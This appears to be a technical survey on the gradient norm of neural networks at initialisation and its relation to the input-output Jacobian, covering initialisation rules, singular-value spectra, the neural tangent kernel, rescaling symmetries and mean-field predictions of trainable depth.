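# Gradient norm at initialisation as a measure of trainability, and its relation to the input-output Jacobian

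## Gradients, Jacobians and what it means for a network to train

The gradient norm at initialisation is the length of the gradient of a neural network's loss at its random starting weights. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Researchers have long used it as an early sign of whether training will work, because a gradient close to zero barely changes the weights and a huge one moves them very far. The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. It describes how a small change in the input grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers. The two are related because the gradient reaches the early layers through the same layer-by-layer derivatives that make up the Jacobian. But the expected size of the gradient depends only on an average over the Jacobian's directions, and two networks with the same average can stretch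 or shrink individual directions very differently.

### The network and its gradient

A feed-forward network passes an input vector x^0 through L layers in turn. Layer l multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W^l, adds a bias vector b^l, and applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to each entry:

h^l = W^l x^(l−1) + b^l,  x^l = φ(h^l)

The entries of h^l are the layer's pre-activations, the entries of x^l are its activations, and the number of entries in each, n_l, is the layer's width. Common choices of φ are the logistic sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1; tanh, which rises from −1 to 1; and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function, so h^L is the network's output.

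The loss C measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. For one example with target y it might be the squared distance |h^L − y|². Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the step

θ ← θ − η ∇C

where θ stands for all the weights and biases together, ∇C is the gradient (the vector of partial derivatives of C with respect to θ), and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent.

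Backpropagation is the standard way to compute ∇C. It starts from the output error e = ∂C/∂h^L, which for the squared distance is 2(h^L − y), and works backwards by the chain rule:

δ^L = e,  δ^l = (W^(l+1) D^l)^T δ^(l+1)

Here δ^l is the error at layer l, D^l is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes φ′(h^l), and T marks the transpose. The matrix W^(l+1) D^l contains the derivatives of one layer's pre-activations with respect to those of the layer below. It is the Jacobian of a single layer. Going back several layers means multiplying by several such matrices, so that

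δ^l = J_l^T e,  with J_l = W^L D^(L−1) ⋯ W^(l+1) D^l

J_l is the partial Jacobian from layer l to the output. Extending the product to the input gives the input-output Jacobian, J = W^L D^(L−1) ⋯ D^1 W^1. The gradient for the weight matrix W^l is δ^l (x^(l−1))^T, so the gradient for each weight is the error at the unit it feeds into times the activation of the unit it comes from.

The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) illustrates exploding and vanishing gradients in their simplest form, using a chain with one weight per layer, whose output is w_1 w_2 ⋯ w_L and whose target is 1. The derivative with respect to any one weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. That product is 2^(L−1) if every weight equals 2, and (½)^(L−1) if every weight equals ½. With 30 layers, it is about 500 million in the first case and about two billionths in the second.

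### Singular values, on one small matrix

When a layer acts on vectors instead of single numbers, it can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is the Jacobian of the function that sends (u, v) to (0.8u + 0.6v, 0.6u + 0.8v). A step in the direction (1, 1) comes out 1.4 times as long, and a step in the direction (1, −1) comes out 0.2 times as long. These factors are the singular values of A. In general, the singular values of a matrix are its stretching factors along a special set of perpendicular directions, and the Jacobian spectrum is the distribution of these factors for the Jacobian. Applying A ten times stretches a step in the first direction about 29-fold and shrinks a step in the second to about a ten-millionth of its length.

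The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for A is √(0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.64) = √2. Its square equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 1.96 + 0.04 = 2. Dividing by the number of singular values gives the mean squared singular value, which is 1 for A. It is also 1 for the identity matrix, so the mean does not distinguish a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged from one that shrinks vectors in one direction to a fifth of their length. Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all the singular values of J lie near 1.

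The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a loss of 0.4u² + 0.6uv + 0.4v², with two parameters u and v, the Hessian is A, and its eigenvalues 1.4 and 0.2 are the curvatures along two directions. (Eigenvalues and singular values coincide for a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues.) The largest eigenvalue, 1.4, is the sharpness. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Above η = 2/1.4, about 1.43, each step along the steep direction overshoots by more than the last, and the loss grows without bound. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, and the flattest direction then limits how fast training converges. The best compromise is η = 1.25, which cuts both distances to three quarters per step. If both curvatures were 1.4,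 a single step with η = 1/1.4 would reach the minimum.

### Drawing the random weights

Initialisation is the random draw of the weights, and two ways of drawing them are common in the literature. In Gaussian initialisation, every entry of W^l is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n_(l−1). Dividing by n_(l−1), the width of the layer below, keeps the sum over that layer's units from growing with their number. Biases start at zero or are drawn at random with a small variance σ_b².

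Orthogonal initialisation uses a matrix Q with Q^T Q equal to the identity, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The usual method is to draw a square Gaussian matrix, factor it into an orthogonal matrix Q and an upper triangular matrix with positive diagonal, and multiply Q by σ_w. Each entry has the same variance as in the Gaussian draw, but the entries are no longer independent.

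For square matrices with σ_w = 1, the orthogonal and Gaussian draws both have a mean squared singular value of 1 (on average, for the Gaussian one). But the singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, while the squared singular values of a Gaussian matrix spread over the whole range from 0 to 4 as the matrix grows. This follows from the Marčenko–Pastur law, a classical result that *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews. The difference grows with depth. As Sun points out, a product of orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal, so a deep network of such layers without activation functions has a Jacobian that preserves every length. The singular values of a product of independent Gaussian matrices spread out further with every factor.

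### Three meanings of "trains well"

People who say that a network trains well may mean that its loss falls at all, that it falls fast, or that the trained network is accurate on new data. Sun similarly distinguishes convergence, speed of convergence and the quality of the final solution, and places test accuracy outside the theory of optimisation.

One learning rate at which the training loss falls clearly below its starting value is enough to show that the loss falls at all. Training speed is harder to compare fairly because it depends on the learning rate. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient ten times larger, but plain gradient descent follows exactly the same path if the learning rate is divided by ten. A shared learning rate may suit one network better than another, so a fair comparison uses the best rate for each. Accuracy on new data is a separate question, because a network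 can fit its training examples quickly and completely and still do poorly on others.

Trainability here means the loss and how fast it falls at a tuned learning rate, not test accuracy. Many experiments report only test or validation accuracy, which is at best indirect evidence about trainability. A network that fails to train will score badly, but a bad score can have other causes.

### Vanishing gradients and the variance rules

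The study of vanishing gradients began with recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their state back in at each time step. Unrolled over time, such a network is a deep feed-forward network with the same weights in every layer. Hochreiter's German-language diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), traced how an error flows back through the time steps. Each step multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of an activation function, so the product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps, and keeping it near 1 is difficult. The usual practice of initialising weights near zero made the problem worse, because it makes the product tiny and learning slow.

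*The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, a later account in English by Hochreiter, quantifies this. The slope of the logistic sigmoid is at most 0.25, so every factor is below 1 as long as the weights are smaller than 4 in absolute value. With weights of absolute value 1, ten steps along any one path reduce the error to at most a millionth of its original size. A larger learning rate does not help, because it scales the influence of recent and distant inputs equally. In one memory task, a conventional gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the network had to store a symbol for 4 steps, and in none at 10 steps.

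Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that gradients can vanish in recurrent networks for reasons other than poor starting weights. To store a bit of information reliably, a network needs stable states that it returns to after small disturbances. Near such a state, the Jacobian of one time step has a norm below 1, which damps the disturbances but also makes the derivative with respect to early states shrink exponentially. They concluded that such a network can resist noise or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both. They added that deep feed-forward networks might have related problems.

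Feed-forward networks offer an easier way out, since each layer has its own weights and nothing obliges it to damp noise. If the draws are independent, one can compute the average effect of a layer and choose the weight variance so that this effect is neutral. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, did so for functions like tanh, which is close to the identity near zero. A pre-activation is a sum of n_in independent terms, one for each unit in the layer below, so a layer multiplies the variance of the forward signal by n_in Var(w). Going backwards, each error is a sum over the n_out units of the layer above, and the factor is n_out Var(w). Both factors should equal 1. Unless the two widths agree that is impossible, and the Glorot rule (also called Xavier initialisation, after Glorot's first name) is the compromise:

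Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

Until then, researchers had commonly drawn weights uniformly between −1/√n_in and 1/√n_in. That gives a variance of 1/(3n_in), so in layers of equal width the variance of the backpropagated error falls to a third at every layer. Glorot and Bengio also measured the Jacobians of single layers in tanh networks, and found an average singular value of about 0.5 under the old practice and about 0.8 under the Glorot rule. The Marčenko–Pastur law predicts 0.49 and 0.85 for layers with no activation function. In such layers, the Glorot rule sets the mean *squared* singular value to 1 but doesn't reduce the spread of the singular values, so their mean is below 1.

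They were surprised to find that, under the old practice, the backpropagated errors shrank towards the input but the weight gradients had roughly the same size in every layer. This happens because a weight's gradient is an error times an activation. Errors shrink towards the input and activations shrink towards the output, so the two effects cancel in layers of equal width. Comparing only the weight gradients of different layers would therefore have revealed no problem, even though all of them become exponentially smaller as the network gets deeper.

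The benefit in training was clear on one task and modest on others. Glorot and Bengio trained tanh networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and chose the learning rate separately for each network. On artificial images of geometric shapes, their rule cut the test error from 27.15% to 15.60%. The error fell from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 1.76% to 1.64% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. These figures measure accuracy on new data. For the geometric shapes, they also reflect optimisation, because the network trained on newly generated images throughout and had no fixed set to memorise.

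ReLU does not fit the assumption that the activation function is close to the identity. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid the calculation for it. Pre-activations are symmetric around zero, and ReLU removes the negative half, so the mean squared activation is half the variance of the pre-activation. A layer then multiplies the variance by ½ n Var(w), and setting this to 1 gives the He rule (or Kaiming initialisation):

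Var(w) = 2/n

The backward calculation has the same factor of ½, because the slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Setting n to either n_in or n_out keeps both the forward and backward signals in range, since the mismatch over the whole network reduces to a ratio of two layer widths.

He and colleagues used the formula to explain why some deep image networks had failed to train when all weights were initialised with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, a practice of the time. For one such network with ten convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image), they calculated that the gradient reaching the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule.

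In their comparison with the Glorot rule on ImageNet photographs, the benefit of the He rule depends on whether "trains well" means training at all, training quickly or reaching a low final error. Under the Glorot rule, the signal in a ReLU network shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or roughly 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. The 30-layer network stalled completely under the Glorot rule, with vanishing gradients, but trained under the He rule. The 22-layer network trained under both, and its error began to fall sooner under the He rule. This is only weak evidence about speed, because the curves show validation error and the paper reports no separate tuning of the learning rate for each rule. In a 14-layer network, the two rules gave nearly identical final error rates of 33.90% and 33.82%. The 30-layer network trained with the He rule ended at 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer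 one.

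## How the gradient norm follows from the Jacobian, and what it leaves out

The variance rules of Glorot and He control the average size of the backpropagated error. The gradient norm also depends on the sizes of the activations and the output error. For a single input, these three effects can be separated exactly.

### The gradient norm for one input

With the error δ^l written as J_l^T e, the weight gradient that backpropagation computes for layer l is

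∂C/∂W^l = (J_l^T e)(x^(l−1))^T

Each entry of this matrix is one entry of J_l^T e times one entry of x^(l−1). The sum of the squared entries is therefore the product of two squared lengths:

|∂C/∂W^l|² = |x^(l−1)|² |J_l^T e|²

Arpit and Bengio (2019), in *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks*, use this identity for ReLU networks, but it holds for any activation function, any width and any weights, random or trained. In a network without biases, the full gradient simply lists the entries of all the layers' gradients, so its squared length is a sum over the layers l = 1, …, L:

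|∇C|² = Σ_l |x^(l−1)|² |J_l^T e|²

Biases change little. The gradient for b^l is δ^l itself, so with biases |x^(l−1)|² becomes |x^(l−1)|² + 1 in each term.

Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, split a weight update into the same three factors. They note that all three must stay bounded for stable learning, and that the partial Jacobian is the one that a poor initialisation can spoil, because it is a product of more matrices the further layer l is from the output.

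For the last layer that product is empty, so J_L is the identity matrix and the gradient for W^L is the output error times the activations below it. J_1 contains every layer except the first, and J = J_1 W^1. So only the gradients of the earliest layers involve nearly the whole input-output Jacobian, which Tarnowski and colleagues study as the most extreme case. The total gradient norm combines products of every length.

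### Averaging over error directions

The identity requires a particular output error e. To get a statement about the network alone, suppose that e has a fixed length but points in a uniformly random direction among the n_L output dimensions. The product of two different entries of e then averages to zero, and each squared entry averages |e|²/n_L. Expanding |J_l^T e|² and taking the average leaves

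E|J_l^T e|² = |e|² (s_1² + s_2² + ⋯)/n_L

where s_1, s_2, … are the singular values of J_l. The fraction is the mean squared singular value. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, prove the identity for any matrix. The number to divide by is the dimension of the vector that the matrix acts on, which here is e. If layer l is narrower than the output, some error directions have no singular value of their own and count as zeros.

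Real output errors are not random, since they depend on the target, but averaging over random weights largely removes the need to assume that they are. Rotating the outputs does not change the distribution of a Gaussian weight matrix in the last layer, so averaging over many draws of the weights gives the same formula for any fixed output error e. The formula is still only approximate for real errors, because they depend on the same weights.

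The mean squared singular value does not determine how the singular values are distributed. For example, it is 1 for both a four-output Jacobian with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 0, 0, 0). Backpropagation through the first preserves the length of every error. The second doubles an error's component in one direction and erases its components in the other three. On average, a quarter of the squared length of a random error of length 1 lies in the surviving direction, so its expected squared length after backpropagation is 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as for the first Jacobian. But about 61% of random errors become shorter, and an error that lies entirely in the three lost directions produces no gradient in layer l or any earlier layer.

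*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) makes the same distinction between the average and the worst case. Dynamical isometry approximately preserves the length of every error vector and the angles between error vectors.

The variation in gradient norm across several random errors can reveal a bad spectrum when the network has four outputs, but not when it has many. For a random error e of length 1, the variance of |J_l^T e|² is 2/(n_L + 2) times the variance of the squared singular values, so it shrinks as the number of outputs grows. Suppose a Jacobian with 1,000 outputs has 500 singular values equal to √2 and 500 equal to zero. The squared length of a backpropagated error is then 1 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.045, even though errors along half of the singular directions backpropagate to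 zero. If the network has a single output, each partial Jacobian has one singular value, and the gradient norm determines it exactly.

Another possible summary of the Jacobian is its largest singular value. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, call a Jacobian stable if its expected largest singular value neither grows nor shrinks exponentially with depth. This measure detects a few exploding directions that an average over many would dilute. It does not detect lost directions. A Jacobian with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) has lost three of its four directions, but its largest singular value is 2, which does not indicate a problem.

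### What one gradient step can gain

Nothing so far explains why the size of the gradient should matter for training. The usual argument looks at a single step. Write g for ∇C and H for the Hessian. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the loss by approximately

−η|g|² + (η²/2) g^T H g

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the correction for curvature. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, minimise this expression over η. If the curvature along the gradient is positive, the best learning rate is |g|²/(g^T H g), and the loss then falls by

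|g|⁴ / (2 g^T H g)

At twice the best learning rate the two terms cancel, and beyond that the loss rises.

The formula is simpler in terms of κ = g^T H g/|g|², the curvature along the gradient. The best learning rate is 1/κ, and it decreases the loss by |g|²/(2κ). Among networks with similar curvature, the one with the larger gradient can therefore reduce the loss more in its first step. A vanishing gradient can be treated as a warning because, if the gradient is tiny and the curvature is not, no learning rate will give a useful step.

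Without the curvature, however, the gradient norm can rank starting points wrongly. The two-parameter loss used earlier, 0.4u² + 0.6uv + 0.4v², has curvature 1.4 along one diagonal and 0.2 along the other. At distance 1 from the minimum along the steep diagonal, the gradient has length 1.4, and the best gradient step lowers the loss by 0.7. At distance 7 along the flat diagonal, the gradient also has length 1.4, but the best step lowers the loss by 4.9. When the two displacements are combined, the gradient is longer, at 1.98, but the best step lowers the loss by only 2.45, from 5.6 to 3.15, because no single learning rate suits both directions.

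The curvature κ cannot exceed the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H, so the best decrease is at least |g|² divided by twice the sharpness. Measuring the sharpness takes more computation than one backward pass, which is partly why the gradient norm alone is appealing.

A good first step also doesn't guarantee that the rest of training will be fast. McCandlish and colleagues list this short-horizon bias among the caveats of their derivation, and write that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". They still found its formulas a helpful guide across eight tasks, from image classification to the video game Dota. But those experiments tested the argument's implications for choosing a batch size, not whether initial gradient norms predict trainability.

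A gradient computed from a batch of B independent examples is the full gradient g plus sampling noise. Its expected squared norm is |g|² + V/B, where V is the total variance of the gradients of individual examples. If V is 100 times |g|², noise makes up half of the expected squared norm on a batch of 100 examples. McCandlish and colleagues call a curvature-weighted version of the ratio V/|g|² the gradient noise scale. They found that it grows as the loss falls, so noise should distort the norm less at initialisation than later in training.

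### Several examples and the neural tangent kernel

A training set has many examples, and their gradients add up as vectors, so they can reinforce or cancel one another. Let G_a be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on input x_a with respect to all the parameters. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) consists of the inner products of these derivatives for every pair of inputs:

Θ_ab = G_a G_b^T

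If the loss is a sum over examples with output errors e_a, its gradient is the sum of the vectors G_a^T e_a, and the squared norm is

|∇C|² = Σ_a Σ_b e_a^T Θ_ab e_b

With a single example, this is the same quantity as before. The kernel can also be written through the partial Jacobians. For a network without biases,

Θ_ab = Σ_l (x_a^(l−1) · x_b^(l−1)) J_l(x_a) J_l(x_b)^T

where the dot marks the inner product of the two activation vectors. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, derive the corresponding formula for very wide networks.

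Each term with a = b depends on only one input. The cross-terms also depend on how similar the two inputs' activations are at every layer, and on how the directions that one Jacobian stretches line up with those of the other. A single-input Jacobian gives neither of these, and knowing all the singular values at both inputs is not enough to compute the cross-terms.

A network with one output, evaluated on two inputs, shows how much the cross-terms matter. Suppose the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters has length 1 at each input, and the two gradients have inner product 0.99 because the network maps the inputs to almost the same activations. If the output errors are 1 and 1, the squared gradient norm is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.99 = 3.98. If they are 1 and −1, it is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. In both cases, the Jacobians and the gradients of the individual examples neither vanish nor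 explode. The total gradient is nearly zero in the second case because the network hardly distinguishes two inputs that need opposite corrections.

The kernel also describes how training continues after the first step. In the limit of infinite width, with a suitable scaling of the weights, it stays constant during training. For a loss of half the squared error, each step of gradient descent then multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector of the kernel by 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.99 for the part of the error that the two inputs share and 0.01 for the difference between them. With η = 0.5, one step removes 99.5% of the shared part and 0.5% of the difference. The eigenvalues limit training as the curvatures of the Hessian do. Combette and colleagues point out that a smaller learning rate compensates for a large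 top eigenvalue but not for the spread of the eigenvalues, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest to the smallest, which is 199 here.

The squared gradient norm is the sum of the squared error components along the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. A large norm may therefore come entirely from the parts of the error that the network learns quickly. Averaging the squared singular values of a Jacobian loses information in the same way, but the gradient norm does so even for networks with a single output.

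The kernel depends on depth even under dynamical isometry, when each J_l J_l^T is close to the identity. Hayase and Karakida (2021), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, studied the kernel for a single input. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as that input's Fisher information matrix, which measures how parameter changes alter the network's predictions. If the activations also keep their length, every layer contributes about equally, and most of the eigenvalues lie near a value proportional to depth. The squared gradient norm for a given output error also grows in proportion to depth, so a 100-layer network has ten times the squared norm of a 10-layer one without being any easier to train. If anything, the deeper network needs more care, since in experiments that trained on one example at a time, Hayase and Karakida found that the appropriate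 learning rate was inversely proportional to depth.

The Jacobian can also shrink with depth while the gradient norm does not. Combette and colleagues analysed wide networks with activation functions such as tanh and sine, without biases and with the weight variance at its critical value. Because these functions flatten large values, the mean squared activation at layer l falls like 1/l. The mean squared singular value of J_l behaves like l/L, so for the full input-output Jacobian it decays like 1/L. Each term of the gradient norm is the product of the mean squared activation and the mean squared singular value, so l cancels. All but the earliest layers therefore contribute roughly 1/L, and the L contributions sum to a constant. This average is the same for Gaussian and orthogonal weights. For networks with many outputs, however, the theory predicts that the spread of the single-input kernel's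 eigenvalues grows with depth for Gaussian weights and shrinks for orthogonal ones. Combette and colleagues confirmed both trends in a sine network 1,024 units wide and 1,024 layers deep.

### Changing the number without changing the function

The raw gradient norm also depends on choices that have nothing to do with what the network computes, such as the scale of the loss and the units of the data. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes the norm, but training follows the same path if the learning rate is adjusted to match. In the one-step formula, the best decrease grows by the same factor as the loss, so the step removes the same fraction of the loss. If a ReLU network without biases receives pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, its Jacobian stays the same, but every activation is 255 times larger, and so are the weight gradients for a given output error.

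Summing the squared gradient norm over layers can hide vanishing gradients. Suppose that the output error and all the activation vectors have length 1, and that the layer factor χ, the mean squared singular value of a single layer's Jacobian, is 0.8. In a wide random network of L layers, layer l then contributes 0.8^(L−l) to the squared norm on average. The total barely changes with depth, from 4.94 with 20 layers to 5.00 with 50, but the first layer of the 50-layer network contributes only about 0.00002. Computing the norm for each layer separately would reveal the problem here, but not in the tanh networks of Glorot and Bengio, where activations that shrank towards the output offset errors that shrank towards the input.

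ReLU networks allow a more drastic change. Multiply W^l by 10 and divide W^(l+1) by 10. Because ReLU turns an input ten times as large into an output ten times as large, the activations x^l grow tenfold, and the next layer undoes the change. The network computes the same function as before, so its loss, its output error e and its input-output Jacobian all stay exactly the same. The weight gradients do not:

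- For W^(l+1), the error is unchanged and the activations are ten times larger, so the gradient is ten times larger.
- For W^l, the activations are unchanged, but the error has passed back through the smaller W^(l+1), so the gradient is a tenth of what it was.

If both layers started with a squared gradient norm of 1, layer l now has 0.01 and layer l+1 has 100, so their sum has risen from 2 to 100.01.

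The change also affects gradient descent. If the two matrices were equally large at first, a step used to change both by the same proportion. Now it changes W^(l+1) ten thousand times as much as W^l, relative to their sizes, so a learning rate small enough for W^(l+1) leaves W^l almost unchanged.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, tested such imbalances on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographed house numbers, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. To create the unbalanced start, they picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, each time multiplying its incoming weights by a random factor, typically around ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. This left the network's function unchanged, but both stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, did considerably worse than from the balanced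 start. In many cases the training error was too high to fit on the plots. They describe choosing the learning rate for each dataset, not for each start, so part of the gap may come from a rate that suited the balanced networks better.

Their method, Path-SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a factor computed from the other weights on the paths through it, and so produces the same sequence of functions from either starting point. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews other methods that keep each neuron's incoming weights at unit length or optimise in a space where equivalent sets of weights are a single point.

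Such a difference may barely appear in the total gradient norm, as an exactly solvable case shows. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) considered a single ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a that learns to imitate another neuron on Gaussian inputs. The neuron's function depends only on the direction of w and the product a|w|, so neurons with the same function can have different values of a² − |w|². Wang compared two initialisations with the same function, one where a² − |w|² was +D and one where it was −D. The neuron with the large output weight aligns with its target in a time proportional to 1/D, and the one with the large input weights in a time proportional to D, so the ratio of the slower time to the faster grows as D². Using a separate learning rate for each would not remove this difference in speed, because the largest curvature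 near the solution is about D/2 in both cases.

Wang splits the squared gradient norm into a part that changes the product a|w| and a part that rotates w. The first part is the same for both starts and grows with D, while the second is far larger for the fast learner. At a typical starting point, the ratio of the two total norms therefore stays bounded as D grows, while the gap between the learning times grows without limit. The faster learner has the larger norm here, but the norm doesn't indicate how much faster it learns.

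In other cases a smaller norm is preferable. For the product of two positive weights a and w, the squared gradient norm is proportional to a² + w², so among pairs with aw = 1 it is smallest when a = w = 1. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) found that in such toy examples, choosing the equivalent weights with the smallest gradient norm is the same as choosing those with the smallest weight norm or the best-conditioned Hessian. These criteria no longer agree in larger networks. The paper proposes another criterion, based on the products of weights along each path through the network. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged but alters how gradient descent changes them, and the method picks the rescaling that makes those changes as even as possible. It does this without listing the paths, of which a standard 18-layer residual network has about 10^53. Applied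 once before training, this rescaling let a network reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the ordinary initialisation in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. The comparison measures accuracy rather than training loss, but it holds the initial function fixed.

Philipp and colleagues instead looked for a measure that rescaling cannot change. They showed that any trainable network can be rewritten so that its Jacobians grow exponentially with depth, and still be trained in the same number of steps, provided that the gradient of each layer is scaled to match. Growing Jacobians alone therefore do not prove that training is hard. Their gradient scale coefficient is the square root of the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian between a layer and the loss, multiplied by the length of the layer's activations and divided by the value of the loss. It measures the relative change in the loss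 for a small relative change in the layer. Multiplying the loss by ten or moving a factor of ten between layers does not change it. It therefore also has the same value for the balanced and unbalanced networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, which train very differently. Because it averages the squared singular values, it also cannot distinguish a Jacobian that preserves every error from one that loses most of them.

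## Wide random networks: predicting the greatest depth that trains

Gradients are easiest to predict when all layers have the same width and their weights come from the same distribution. If the layers are also very wide, each multiplies the average squared gradient by almost the same amount, the layer factor χ. Researchers have used χ to predict, before training, how deep a network can be and still train.

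### From one layer to many

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed the size of a signal through a wide network with Gaussian weights. Let q^l be the mean squared pre-activation at layer l. Each pre-activation is a sum of many independent terms, so across a wide layer the pre-activations are close to normally distributed with variance q^l. The variance then obeys the recursion

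q^l = σ_w² E[φ(√q^(l−1) z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. With tanh, q^l approaches a fixed point q*, a variance that each further layer reproduces. This often took only about four layers, and simulations of single networks with 1,000 units per layer agreed well with the theory.

Once the variance has settled, every layer's Jacobian W^(l+1) D^l has the same statistics. The squared weights average σ_w² divided by the width, and D^l multiplies each column of weights by a slope of the activation function. The mean squared singular value of one layer is therefore

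χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Larger weights raise χ directly. They also raise q*, which pushes more tanh units into the flat part of the curve and so lowers their slopes.

The factors of successive layers multiply, so the mean squared singular value after L layers is χ^L, as Pennington and colleagues note. Over 100 layers, χ = 0.9 gives about 0.000027 and χ = 1.1 gives about 13,800. The root-mean-square length of a backpropagated error shrinks about 200-fold in the first case and grows about 117-fold in the second. The mean squared singular value stays constant with depth only at criticality, χ = 1, though the individual singular values can still spread widely.

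For tanh, the critical choices of σ_w² and σ_b² form a curve, but ReLU has only one, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. ReLU's slope is zero for half of its inputs whatever their variance, so χ = σ_w²/2, which equals 1 only when σ_w² = 2 (the He rule). The recursion then becomes q^l = q^(l−1) + σ_b², which converges only if σ_b² = 0.

### Order, chaos and two depth scales

The same χ describes what happens to two similar inputs on the way forward. Let c^l be the correlation between their pre-activations at layer l. When the variance is at q*, Poole and colleagues' theory gives

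c^l = (σ_w² E[φ(u_1) φ(u_2)] + σ_b²)/q*

where u_1 and u_2 are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c^(l−1). Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. The slope of this map at c = 1 is χ, which determines whether nearby inputs move together or apart.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where any two inputs converge to the same pre-activations and gradients vanish. If χ is above 1, a tanh network is in the chaotic phase, where even very similar inputs drift apart until their correlation reaches a value c* below 1, and gradients explode. In the simulations of Poole and colleagues, correlations typically took about 20 layers to settle, much longer than the variance did.

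Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned these rates into two depth scales. The gradient scale is the number of layers over which the mean squared error grows or shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7:

ξ_∇ = 1/|ln χ|

The correlation scale ξ_c is the number of layers over which the gap between c^l and its final value shrinks by the same factor:

ξ_c = −1/ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u_1) φ′(u_2)])

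with u_1 and u_2 now at their final correlation c*. In the ordered phase c* is 1, so the two scales are equal. For χ = 0.9 they are 9.5 layers, and for χ = 0.99 they are about 100. Both become infinite at criticality. In the chaotic phase they generally differ, because one describes the growth of gradients and the other the loss of information about how similar the inputs were.

To check the gradient theory, Schoenholz and colleagues built random networks with 240 layers of 300 units and measured the gradient of an MNIST classification loss at each layer. The squared gradient norm changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, and the fitted depth scales agreed well with the predicted ones. The largest deviations occurred near criticality, which they attributed mainly to finite size. The agreement is reassuring because the derivation assumes that the weights in the backward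 pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights.

### The depth at which training stops

Schoenholz and colleagues' main experiment compared ξ_c with the depth beyond which networks no longer trained. They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4 and σ_b² fixed at 0.05. They recorded training accuracy, which makes this a more direct test of trainability than most. The paper does not give a width for these runs. Pabari and Zhou repeated the experiment with other activation functions in a Stanford student project, *A Mean-Field Theory of Training Deep Neural Networks*. They used 300 units and cited the original paper for that choice.

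Networks trained when their depth was no more than about 6ξ_c. The same boundary fitted both datasets, training runs from 200 to 14,000 steps, and both plain stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight. By this rule, networks can train with up to about 57 layers when χ = 0.9 and about 600 when χ = 0.99. Training a 300-layer network in the ordered phase requires a χ of at least 0.98. Networks closer to criticality also appeared to train faster.

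Nobody has derived the factor of six from theory. At a depth of 6ξ_c in the ordered phase, the mean squared singular value has fallen to e^−6, or 0.25%, so the error is still about a twentieth of its original length. A larger learning rate could compensate for this if gradient size were the only problem, but differences between inputs have shrunk as well. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the covariance between the gradients of two different inputs also decays over ξ_c, and they suggested that consistent gradients across similar examples are especially important for training.

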